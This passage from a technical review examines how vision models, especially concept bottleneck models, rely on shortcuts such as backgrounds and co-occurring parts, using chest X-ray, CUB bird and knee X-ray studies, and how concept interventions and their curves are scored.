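Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 X-rays, three for each finding in each version. The pictures without lungs contained 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs had been removed. This is weak evidence against the idea that the pictures without lungs contain many ordinary signs of disease, because there was only one reader, who didn't know the direction of the beam and also found the complete pictures difficult. The resident also had to name the findings, while AUC measures only how well a network ranks pictures.

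In detecting an enlarged heart, the networks were influenced by pacemakers as well as the heart. On pictures without lungs, they were influenced by areas near the edge that had no obvious meaning. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the influential pixels were concentrated in the chest. At the hospital whose data the networks had trained on, this measure distinguished correct alarms from false ones about as well as a coin toss, so influence in the right place doesn't show that an alarm is correct.

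### Tight and loose lung masks

Training networks on the lungs alone might help if the surrounding areas mislead them. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) tried this with 10,486 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and two kinds of network. They widened each lung mask by 15 pixels (tight) or 50 pixels (loose) and hid everything outside it. The networks learned to recognise five abnormalities, and an X-ray counted as normal if all five scores were low.

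| Network | Pictures | Average AUC, five abnormalities | Pneumonia | Normal or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | original | 0.794 | 0.711 | 0.772 |
| ResNet-50 | tight mask | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.769 |
| ResNet-50 | loose mask | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.791 |
| DenseNet-121 | original | 0.783 | 0.706 | 0.777 |
| DenseNet-121 | tight mask | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.777 |
| DenseNet-121 | loose mask | 0.782 | 0.698 | 0.773 |

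Tight masks slightly reduced accuracy, especially for pneumonia, and loose masks recovered most of the loss. This fits the finding that standard masks leave out lung tissue, though the differences are small. ResNet-50 got better at identifying normal X-rays with loose masks, but DenseNet-121 didn't, so the gain may not be a general effect of masking.

Removing everything but the lungs thus barely lowered these networks' scores, while the PadChest networks still scored high with the lungs removed. Both results are possible if the lungs and their surroundings carry much the same information about the label. In that case, retraining can't show which of the two a network uses when it has both.

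The study is also a poor test of whether masking removes spurious correlations. Miao and colleagues trained and tested the networks on X-rays from one hospital, so any quirks of that hospital would have helped the unmasked networks. They also split the data by image, so X-rays of the same patient could appear in both sets. This could affect the comparison if the area outside the lungs makes patients easier to recognise, although they argue that it doesn't because every network had the same split.

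### Cues inside the region

Some misleading cues lie over the lungs. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network with an AUC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Masking everything outside the lungs would leave much of the tube visible. Masking can't separate scanner noise from the lungs either, because the noise covers the whole image.

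Realistic editing can help where masking can't. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that adds one disease to a normal X-ray without leaving a blank area. All the existing networks the researchers tested changed their scores for other diseases after the edit. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the score for a hernia. These changes may not all be errors, since some diseases occur together and the generator may have added signs of a second disease.

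## Do concept predictions depend on the part of the image they name?

The X-ray studies hid the region that should decide a whole diagnosis. Researchers can run the same test on each concept in a concept bottleneck model, because most concepts name a part. If the concept predictor gets "red wing" from the wing, hiding the wing should change the score, but hiding the sky or the head should not, because both are nuisance context for this concept.

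### Looking for the pixels behind a concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottleneck models on CUB and drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score. The maps for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and none of the three mapping methods marked the leg when the concept was leg colour. The models had predicted these concepts correctly, so prediction errors don't explain the maps. But the maps are individual examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to bottleneck models.

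Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a score. They crop each photograph to the bird and draw a saliency map for one concept. They then place a box of 90×90 pixels around the map's highest point and check whether the named part, which CUB's annotators had marked, lies inside the box. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c}\mathbb{1}\{\text{part}_c(x) \subseteq \text{box}_c(x)\},$$

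where $C$ is the number of concepts and $I_c$ is the set of pictures that show concept $c$. Ordinary bottleneck models built on eight different networks scored between 11.7 and 26.2 out of 100. A randomly placed box would also contain the part now and then, so these scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values. The three transformers scored lowest, which may partly reflect the mapping method, since its designers had convolutional networks in mind.

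One of their examples uses masking and needs no saliency map. A model gave a probability of 86.4% that a bird had a grey forehead. With the bird's head removed from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%.

The paper's model compares each location in the picture with learned patterns for object parts, whereas the usual design averages features over the whole picture. It scored 42.4 to 70.5 and identified species more accurately than the ordinary bottleneck model for all eight networks. Making concept predictions depend more on the parts they name therefore does not have to reduce accuracy.

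### Locality leakage

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, looked for the largest change in a concept score that pixels outside the named part can cause. For a picture $x$ and $k$ concepts, they define

$$\text{locality leakage} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g(x')_j - g(x)_j\big|,$$

where $g(x)_j$ is the score of concept $j$ and $x'$ is any picture identical to $x$ inside the region that concept $j$ needs. A value of 0 means that nothing outside can move any score. A value of 1 means that outside changes can move every score all the way from one end of its scale to the other. Despite the similar name, information leakage is a different problem, which concerns what the scores reveal about the label.

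The search for the maximum uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the small changes to the pixels outside the region that would move the score most and makes them, while leaving the pixels inside untouched.

The first experiments used simple drawings with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts were "is a triangle" and "is a square" for each position. The shapes were independent, so one could not be predicted from another. All the networks, which had three to seven layers, learned the concepts perfectly. Their locality leakage was still at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for every seven-layer network. Longer training increased the leakage. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced it to 0.5 but lowered accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately distorted pictures, left it between 0.6 and 0.9.

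Raman and colleagues also hid parts in the usual way, by blacking them out. The last two columns of the table show the average change in the concept score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Concept embedding models and ProbCBM are newer variants that represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. ProbCBM also models uncertainty. Label-free models get their concepts from a language model, so they need no concept labels from people.

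| Pictures | Model | Locality leakage | Named part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | ordinary, seven layers | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | concept embedding | 0.72 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.64 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | ordinary, seven layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | label-free | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | concept embedding | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
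| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | ordinary, seven layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | concept embedding | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The two measures disagree on the shapes. The ordinary model has the worst possible leakage, yet it behaves almost as it should under masking, with a large change when the named shape is masked and a small one when another shape is. The search for the maximum can produce pixel patterns that no real picture contains, so high leakage shows that outside pixels can move a concept score, but not that they usually do. Raman and colleagues also penalised large distortions and still found slightly altered pictures with leakage near 1.

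The newer variants have lower leakage, but the masking results don't support the researchers' description of them as a potential panacea. On the shapes, these models responded almost as strongly to the wrong shape as to the right one. On CUB, their scores hardly changed whichever part was hidden.

For the ordinary model on CUB, hiding the named part changed concept predictions barely more than hiding an unrelated one. Masking with the average colour instead of black gave similar results. This is partly because most concepts are absent from any given bird. If a bird has no red on its wings, hiding them should leave the "red wing" score near zero, so the average change is small even for a good concept predictor. But when the researchers looked only at confident predictions of tail colour and tail shape, large masks over the tail still changed them little. They suspect that the models infer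 the tail from other parts, such as the chest.

More varied training data seems to help. Another test compared real pictures with the same true value for a concept and recorded the largest difference between their scores. This difference shrank as the training pictures covered more combinations of concepts. The test is less specific than masking, though, because the pictures also differ inside the named part.

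### Concept labels that belong to the species

The way researchers label CUB encourages models to infer one part from another. As explained earlier, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same 112 concept values, by majority vote. Each concept is then a function of the species, $c_j = m_j(y)$. If $x_R$ is any piece of the photograph, the best prediction of the concept from that piece is

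$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x_R) = \sum_{y\,:\,m_j(y)=1} P(y \mid x_R).$$

The probability of a concept is the sum of the probabilities of all the species that have it. If the beak identifies a bird as a western gull, it therefore also determines the predicted colour of the wings and legs. Even the sea in the background helps, to the extent that it narrows down the species. Held-out test images don't reveal this, because their concept labels also come from the species.

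Some labels are wrong for the bird in the picture. Koh and colleagues mention birds whose appearance varies with sex or age. If most photographs of a species show red males, the brown females are also labelled "red", and a network that identified their colour correctly would be marked wrong. Other labels describe parts that are hidden. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but the researchers did not use this in training. A gull sitting on the water still has a label for its leg colour, which the network can only match by inferring it from the rest of the picture.

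The knee X-rays have labels for each knee, which should reduce the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists assessed the concepts only in participants who had reached grade 2, the standard threshold for arthritis on an X-ray, in some knee at some visit. The dataset's users set these concepts to zero for everyone else, so for those participants "no bone spurs" was inferred from their low grades, not read from the image.

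Labels for each picture would not be enough by themselves, because real concepts go together. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well a predictor can do without looking at the named part at all. Suppose it knows some other concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values serve as clues to the missing concept. Each clue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures and points to the right value with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

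$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten clues, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ (invented numbers), the bound is about 8%. The second term assumes that the clues occur roughly independently, since ten clues that always appear together cover no more birds than one. Under that assumption, the result explains why high concept accuracy is weak evidence that a network uses the named part.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

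One way to test whether a network predicts crown colour from the crown itself or from the species is to show it a bird whose crown doesn't match its species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) presents 38,400 generated pictures, each showing a CUB species with one attribute swapped. In the paper's example, a bottleneck model given a blue jay with a yellow crown predicts exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

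Such pictures are hard to make, because an image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw a normal blue jay. Bader and colleagues use a generator that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. They run it twice in parallel from the same noise, once for a blue jay with a yellow crown and once for any bird with a yellow crown. Where the two runs predict similar noise, both continue with the average. This link weakens at each step, so the first run picks up the yellow crown but still produces a blue jay. The researchers discard the second picture.

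They filtered the results heavily:

1. They kept 33 species that the generator draws well. A classifier trained on CUB had to identify all 20 trial pictures of a species.
2. They chose 45 attributes that a question-answering model recognised in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
3. For each pair of species and new attribute, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which this model was most confident of the new attribute.
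4. People checked 40 pictures per attribute. After the researchers dropped attributes and pairs that did badly, 32 attributes and 768 pairs remained.

None of the bottleneck models detected the new attribute in more than 45.7% of the pictures, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Human annotators detected it in 94.0%. According to the project page of EML Munich, the researchers' group, the same models are highly accurate on the original CUB photographs, even when scored only on the attributes used in SUB. The group also tested vision-language models, which pick the best match from a set of attributes, such as all the crown colours. These detected the new attribute more often than chance, but recognised that the old one was gone less often than chance.

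The 45.7% score isn't clear evidence that the network memorised species, because every picture in this test contains the new attribute and most CUB concepts are usually absent. A network that leans towards predicting "absent" could therefore score below half. Generated pictures may also look unfamiliar in ways unrelated to the swap, but this seems a smaller concern because a classifier trained on CUB could identify the same species in generated pictures without a swap. The vision-language models' errors are harder to attribute to these causes, because the models had to choose one attribute from the group and often chose the one typical of the species.

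### Parts predicted from other parts

The misleading evidence in SUB is mostly the rest of the bird, so cutting out the background would not remove it. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how well the features of one part predict the attributes of another. They used pretrained transformers, the kind of network on which many concept models are built, and split each object into parts with a separate program. For every part, they trained a simple classifier to predict all the attributes, then computed

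$$\text{part specificity} = \text{precision from the right parts} - \text{precision from the other parts},$$

where precision means mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the head predicts wing colour as well as the wing does, the result is zero.

The group compared late and early masking, as in its 2023 study of backgrounds. Here, early masking prevents the network from combining information from different parts at any layer.

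| Pictures | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.017 to 0.047 | 0.040 to 0.070 |
| CelebA | 0.018 to 0.094 | 0.241 to 0.272 |

With late masking, the wrong part of the image predicts a concept nearly as well as the right part on both datasets. On faces, part specificity is several times higher with early masking, so the transformers must have spread information about hats and smiles across the whole face. Averaging the features under a map drawn over the mouth therefore does not show that a concept comes from the mouth.

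On birds, part specificity stays low even when the network receives only one part at a time. Aniraj and colleagues explain this by real correlations between the attributes, since a bird's head is often the same colour as its wings. Early masking guarantees that a wing prediction comes from the wing, but it is hard to tell from CUB alone whether a model has learned what "wing" means.

Chest X-rays gave a similar result. The researchers checked how often the most predictive part of the image overlapped with the area that radiologists had outlined for a finding. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, this happened 53% of the time on average with late masking and 62% with early masking. For collapsed lungs, the figure rose from 40% to 90%, but probably on very few images, since every value reported for this finding is a multiple of 10%. A model they trained in two stages, which finds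 the parts and then processes each separately, averaged 76% but needed roughly twice as much computation.

### Concepts extracted after training

Researchers also look for concepts in ordinary classifiers that were never trained on concept labels. A common method takes a trained network and a few pictures in which people have outlined the concept, such as a fox. It then trains a small linear classifier on the network's internal features to tell fox locations from all others. This concept classifier can learn features of the scenery around the fox as well as features of the fox.

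Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested this for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. They pasted outlined objects onto ten kinds of scenery and measured how well the predicted outlines overlapped with the true ones. The table gives some of the changes in overlap, relative to the average over arbitrary backgrounds, for concept classifiers trained on ordinary pictures.

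| Concept | Field | Water | Indoors | Machinery | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1.9% | −1.1% | +8.4% | −0.3% | +2.1% |
| Horse | +8.0% | +2.9% | −12.5% | −15.1% | −0.1% |
| Cow | +8.8% | +6.1% | −19.1% | −17.9% | +0.2% |
| Red fox | +3.5% | +3.7% | −10.0% | −15.4% | −0.9% |
| Aeroplane | +11.3% | +8.5% | −19.9% | −26.9% | −0.2% |

The concept classifier seems to have learned to associate cats with indoor scenes, because it works best on them indoors, where people photograph cats. Background clutter could explain much of the rest, since almost every object is harder to outline against machinery than against an open field. Boats did better on fields (+18.0%) than on water (+14.0%), whereas a learned link between boats and water would favor water.

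Schwalbe and colleagues stress the danger of missing animals on roads, but their figures give little support for this. On roads, horses, cows and foxes were within 1% of their average, and the larger losses were for objects such as boats and street signs. The backgrounds themselves may also cause some of the drops. Potted plants lost 16.5% in front of gardens, perhaps because the concept classifier also marked plants in the garden.

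Training the concept classifier on objects pasted onto random scenery made it better on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs, and one pasted version per picture was enough. A weakness that disappears after this training probably came from the example pictures, while one that persists may come from the network's own features. An earlier paper, *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022), examines those features directly by tracing a prediction back through one internal channel at a time to the pixels behind it. In one picture, a channel that responds to vertical bars helped a network outline a horse by detecting the bars of a hurdle.

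### What TravelingBirds shows

The best evidence for concept bottlenecks comes from TravelingBirds, a dataset in which Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own randomly chosen type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings between species and backgrounds for testing.

They trained three kinds of bottleneck model. In the joint model, the concept predictor and the label predictor train together. In the sequential model, the concept predictor trains first, and the label predictor then trains on its scores. In the independent model, the label predictor trains on the true concepts.

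| Model | Label errors, CUB | Label errors, TravelingBirds | Concept errors, CUB | Concept errors, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

On the shuffled pictures, the bottleneck models' label error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard model's, although they were higher on ordinary photographs. All the models in the shuffled-picture test were trained and tested on pasted pictures, so unfamiliar edges can't explain the difference.

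Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. If black-billed cuckoos always appear on a forest path in training, a network can identify the species from the path. The path is a much poorer clue to "white crown", because at least ten species share each concept, and each species appears in a different type of place. A network would have to learn ten or more types of place to predict "white crown" without looking at the crown.

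A network could still learn to predict concepts from the background. Each type of place belongs to one species and each species has fixed concept labels, so the place determines all 112 concept values in the training pictures. Concept error roughly doubled in the new scenes, which suggests that the networks learned some of this. An error of 7% is also not far below the 10% or so that a network would get by marking every concept absent. Part of the rise may have other causes, such as the birds being harder to see. A test with pasted birds in their familiar places would have separated these causes from reliance on the background.

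TravelingBirds chooses places at random, which also makes it an easier test for concepts than ordinary photographs are. Its species with a hooked seabird bill are no more likely than others to appear by the sea. Most of these species do appear by the sea in real photographs, so sharing the concept among many species doesn't weaken its link with water. A concept predictor trained on ordinary gull photographs could still learn to infer the bill from the waves.

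## How is a concept corrected, and how is the effect scored?

Later studies of concept intervention build on a procedure from Koh and colleagues. It simulates a person looking at the picture and correcting one of the model's concept values, but the correct value comes from the dataset instead of a person.

1. Run the concept predictor on a test picture and keep its list of scores.
2. Replace the scores of some chosen concepts with their true values and leave the rest alone.
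3. Run the label predictor on the edited list.
4. Correct more concepts and repeat, until every concept has its true value.
5. Do the same for all the test pictures, and plot accuracy or error against the number of corrected concepts. This plot is the intervention curve.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, put steps 2 and 3 into a formula. In slightly different symbols, if $S$ is the set of corrected concepts, the new list and label are

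$$\tilde{c}_j = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } j \in S,\\ \hat{c}_j & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \hat{y} = f(\tilde{c}).$$

It has the same form as the formula for background masking, with concepts in place of pixels. The networks' weights stay as they were.

### An example with three concepts

Suppose a model has to tell a western gull from a black-footed albatross. Its label predictor is linear, and the weights are again invented:

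- western gull = 1 × (hooked seabird bill) + 2 × (white crown) + 1 × (yellow bill)
- black-footed albatross = 3 × (hooked seabird bill)

The photograph shows a gull against the light. All three concepts are truly present, but the concept predictor is unsure of two of them.

| Corrected | Hooked bill | White crown | Yellow bill | Gull | Albatross | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | albatross |
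| crown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | gull |
| crown, yellow bill | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | gull |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | gull |

Correcting the crown alone flips the label to gull. Correcting only the yellow bill leaves the label wrong, with the gull at 2.5 and the albatross at 2.7. Correcting only the hooked bill makes the gull's position slightly worse (2.2 against 3.0), because albatrosses also have hooked bills and the albatross has the larger weight on that concept. If the researcher corrected the crown last, the label would stay wrong until the final step. The order of correction can therefore change the middle of a curve but not its start or end.

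### Which value to write in

In the example, the label predictor receives probabilities, so correcting a concept means writing 1 or 0. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues pass on raw scores instead. A raw score $\ell$ can be any number, and the probability it stands for is

$$\sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}.$$

No finite raw score gives a probability of exactly 1, so the researchers correct a concept by setting its raw score to the 95th percentile of its scores over the training pictures if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. For example, if 95% of the training pictures score below 3 for "white crown", correcting the concept for a bird that has a white crown means setting its raw score to 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

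These percentiles are a convention. As *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out, a bottleneck model defines how to map a score to a concept but not a concept to a score, so it doesn't determine which score a true concept should have.

The rule also works oddly for rare concepts. A concept that only ten of the 200 species share is present in about 5% of the training pictures. If the concept predictor scores those pictures above all the others, the 95th percentile lies at the border between "present" and "absent". Correcting the concept to "present" then gives it a score that would normally indicate a doubtful case.

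Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentiles were partly why corrections worked less well on models that use raw scores. They trained another joint model whose label predictor received probabilities. Corrections helped this model but not the joint model with raw scores. However, the probability model's error before any correction was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9% for raw scores, perhaps because squeezing scores into the 0 to 1 range makes training harder. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) also feeds probabilities to the label predictor.

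Some models round each probability to 0 or 1 before computing the label. Shin and colleagues found that these "hard" models start with a higher error than "soft" ones, which keep the probabilities. The gap shrinks as the researcher corrects more concepts, and it shrinks faster if the researcher corrects the most uncertain ones first.

In other models, correcting one concept also changes the scores of the rest. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small module to a trained model that estimates how its concepts vary together. If a researcher changes the raw score of concept $j$ from $\mu_j$ to $\eta_j$, the expected score of every other concept $k$ becomes

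$$\bar{\mu}_k = \mu_k + \frac{\Sigma_{kj}}{\Sigma_{jj}}\,(\eta_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\Sigma_{kj}$ is the covariance of the two scores and $\Sigma_{jj}$ the variance of the corrected one. If black wings and black tails tend to go together, correcting the wing to black also raises the score for a black tail. This makes better use of a person's time, but it complicates the test. A large gain from correcting the wing no longer means that the label predictor gives the wing much weight, because the gain may come from the tail.

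### Groups of concepts and hidden parts

Many of CUB's concepts are alternative answers to the same question, such as "red wing" and "black wing". A person would look at the wing once and name its colour, so Koh and colleagues correct all the wing-colour concepts together.

Curves for groups and for single concepts look different even when the results are much the same. Shin and colleagues corrected concepts in random order and needed 43 of the 112 single concepts, or 11 of the 28 groups, to halve the error. Both are just under 40% of the total, yet the curve for groups looks about four times as steep. Comparing slopes between two papers therefore requires the same unit on the horizontal axis.

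A person couldn't correct concepts for parts that the photograph doesn't show. Koh and colleagues write in their main text that they leave the scores of these concepts unchanged, but in their appendix that they set them to 0. A 0 means "absent", so if the species-level label for western gulls includes pink legs, a 0 for pink legs counts as evidence against that species.

Shin and colleagues tried the zero rule on pictures for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. Leaving hidden concepts unchanged is the better rule.

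### How training affects the response

The three ways of training a bottleneck model differ in what the label predictor learns from. Let $L_Y$ be the penalty for wrong labels and $L_C$ the penalty for wrong concepts. The label predictor $f$ minimises

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{independent:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),\, y_i\big),\\
\text{sequential:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{with } g \text{ already trained},\\
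\text{joint:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i \big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i),\, c_i\big)\big] \quad \text{together with } g.
\end{aligned}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight joint training gives to predicting the concepts. With $\lambda$ near zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary classifier whose concept scores need not match the concepts. With a very large $\lambda$, it behaves like the sequential model.

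An independent label predictor is trained only on true concepts, so a fully corrected list matches its training inputs and a list of predictions does not. Sequential and joint models train the label predictor on predicted concepts, so for them the corrected list is the unfamiliar input. Masked images create the same kind of mismatch for a model trained on unmasked ones.

Koh and colleagues measure error on the knee X-rays as a root mean square, roughly the typical distance from the true grade on a scale from 0 to 3. As expected, the independent model had the highest error without corrections, at 0.435 compared with 0.418 for the other two models, and the lowest error with all ten concepts corrected. Corrections also helped it more on the bird photographs.

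Correcting two concepts cut the knee-grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That is a large gain, but the researchers corrected the most helpful concepts first, ranked by how much correcting each one alone helped on held-out data. For the birds, they corrected groups of concepts in random order, and it took several groups to get a large gain. The difference between the two curves is therefore weak evidence of which model relies more on its concepts.

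A joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$, far below the usual value of 1 for this task, got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. Its concept scores had diverged from the true concepts, so the true values were the wrong inputs for its label predictor. Naming a model's concepts doesn't guarantee that its scores measure them.

Shin and colleagues also found that corrections usually help most after independent training. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease photographs labeled with clinical concepts, corrections raised the error of models trained in other ways.

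Researchers can also prepare a model for corrections during training. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) describes a method that has a 25% chance of replacing each predicted concept with its true value, so the label predictor learns from a mix of predicted and true concepts. This made the concept embedding models respond much more strongly to corrections, but it did not have this effect on the other bottleneck models in the study.

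### Deliberately wrong corrections

An intervention curve can be flat for at least two reasons. The predicted label may not depend on the concepts, or the model may have few errors left to fix. Setting concepts to wrong values helps distinguish these cases, because label accuracy should fall if the label depends on the concepts.

Suppose the gull from the example is in good light and all three concepts have a value of 0.9. "Gull" scores 3.6 and "albatross" scores 2.7, so the label is already right and correcting a concept can't improve it. Setting the white crown to 0 lowers the gull score to 1.8, and the label changes to "albatross".

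The test in *Concept Embedding Models* used both kinds of correction on CUB and CelebA:

- Models with a single number per concept lost accuracy quickly when the corrections were wrong.
- The embedding models withstood a few wrong corrections but got worse as the number grew.
- Hybrid models barely reacted to either kind.

A hybrid model adds unnamed numbers to its list of concepts, which gives it a residual channel through which other information reaches the label predictor. Its accuracy was high before any correction, and only the corrections showed how little of that accuracy came from the named concepts. Huang and colleagues likewise read the two curves together as a sign of whether a model bypasses its bottleneck.

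Embedding models tolerate a few errors, which helps a user who sometimes makes mistakes. But *Concept Embedding Models* suggests that the embedding for a wrong value still carries information about the label. If so, the predicted label depends on more than whether the concept is present, and the tolerance comes partly from information leakage.

A drop after wrong corrections can also have a cause similar to missingness bias. Changing single concepts at random can produce a bird with two wing colours or none, and the label predictor may fail because it has never received such a combination. Copying in all the values of another species avoids this and lets researchers predict which label should result. If they give a gull all the concepts of an albatross, the label should become "albatross".

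Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a different control. Their model computes concept scores for the picture and for each class name, then picks the class whose scores best match the picture's. They raised the score of every concept labelled as present by a fixed amount, rather than overwriting it. In the control, they raised the same number of scores per picture but shuffled which concepts were raised.

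| Edit | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| raise the concepts labelled as present | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| raise shuffled concepts | 81.08% | 53.54% |

Raising scores is not enough to improve accuracy, so the gains must depend on which concepts the researchers raised. But the concept labels may partly reveal the true class. For the training pictures, an object detector searched only for concepts on the true class's list. If the researchers labelled the test pictures the same way, every raised concept was on that list, even if the detector was wrong to find it in the picture. Shuffling would remove both this hint and the meaning of the concepts.

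Shi and colleagues also counted corrected errors and new errors separately, which a net gain combines. On CUB, using the true concepts fixed 60.67% of the original errors but made 9.92% of the originally correct answers wrong. Because there were more than three times as many correct answers as errors, the new errors offset over half of the corrections.

### Reading the start, the slope and the end

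Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) published curves that differ in all three respects in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. Their method adds a training penalty that limits the mutual information between the picture and the concept scores, which is meant to keep out information that the concepts' names don't cover. They corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts and averaged five repetitions. The table gives the curves' starting points on CUB and describes how they continue.

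| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Course of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| soft, joint | 70.8% | dips in the middle |
| soft, joint, with the penalty | 72.6–72.7% | rises with every group |
| hard, joint | 65.0% | rises slowly at first, ends high |
| hard, independent | 64.4% | rises slowly at first, ends high |

The starting point is the model's accuracy before any concepts are corrected, which depends on much more than the concepts. When Galliamov and colleagues trained the soft joint model for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, it started at 79.5%, although its concept accuracy hardly changed. A model that starts low has more room to improve, so a large total gain may only mean that training stopped early.

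The slope shows how much each further correction helps. Galliamov and colleagues attribute the dips in the soft joint model's curve to leakage, which makes its scores unstable when some of them change. Leakage could cause such dips because true values overwrite the extra information that the scores carried. But partway along the curve, the label predictor also receives a mix of true values and predictions, which it never received in training. The penalty might help with either problem, so the smoother curve doesn't show which one caused the dips.

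A simpler explanation for the hard models' slow start is that rounding turns a doubtful score into a definite 0 or 1, and a few corrections can't make up for all the wrong values. Once most of the concept values are true, rounding does no more harm, and the true values completely replace the wrong ones.

The curve ends at the accuracy with every concept corrected, which depends on the concept set and the label predictor but not on the concept predictor. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, correcting every concept left 0% error on CUB but about 29% on SkinCon. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) notes that a label predictor can be wrong even when it receives the right concepts. The concept set may also be incomplete. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, about 13% error remained after all corrections, compared with none when they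 hid nothing.

The perfect score at the end of the CUB curve is less impressive than it looks, because concept values are assigned per species. Correcting all of them gives the label predictor a description of the species, which it only has to match to one of the 200 it has already learned. This affects much of the literature, since 72 of the 123 papers on bottleneck models counted in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) use CUB. The end of the curve is more informative on the knee X-rays, where concept values are assigned to each knee.

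### Scores for a whole curve

Many studies reduce the curve to one number. If $A(i)$ is the accuracy after correcting $i$ groups out of $n$, Galliamov and colleagues compute

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(i), \qquad \text{gain per group} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A(i) - A(i-1)\big) = \frac{A(n) - A(0)}{n}.$$

The area under the curve is the average accuracy along it. The intermediate values cancel out in the gain per group, so a steady curve and one with a deep dip get the same score if their first and last values match.

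Their reported areas are also hard to reconcile with their other results. On CUB, the soft joint model with one version of the penalty has an area of 65.6, but its curve starts at 72.7% and is supposed to rise with every group. The average over such a curve can't be lower than its start, so the two numbers must come from different set-ups.

Starting accuracy and area can rank models differently. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments on CUB, an ordinary bottleneck model started at 67.4% and had an area of 0.955, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained from scratch to represent how concepts vary together started lower, at 65.5%, but had an area of 0.967. The second model is the better choice only for someone who will make corrections.

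Skirzyński and colleagues add a comparison that the curve alone leaves out. Besides the improvement over the model's own start, they compute

$$\text{gain over a black box} = \text{accuracy after corrections} - \text{accuracy of an ordinary classifier}.$$

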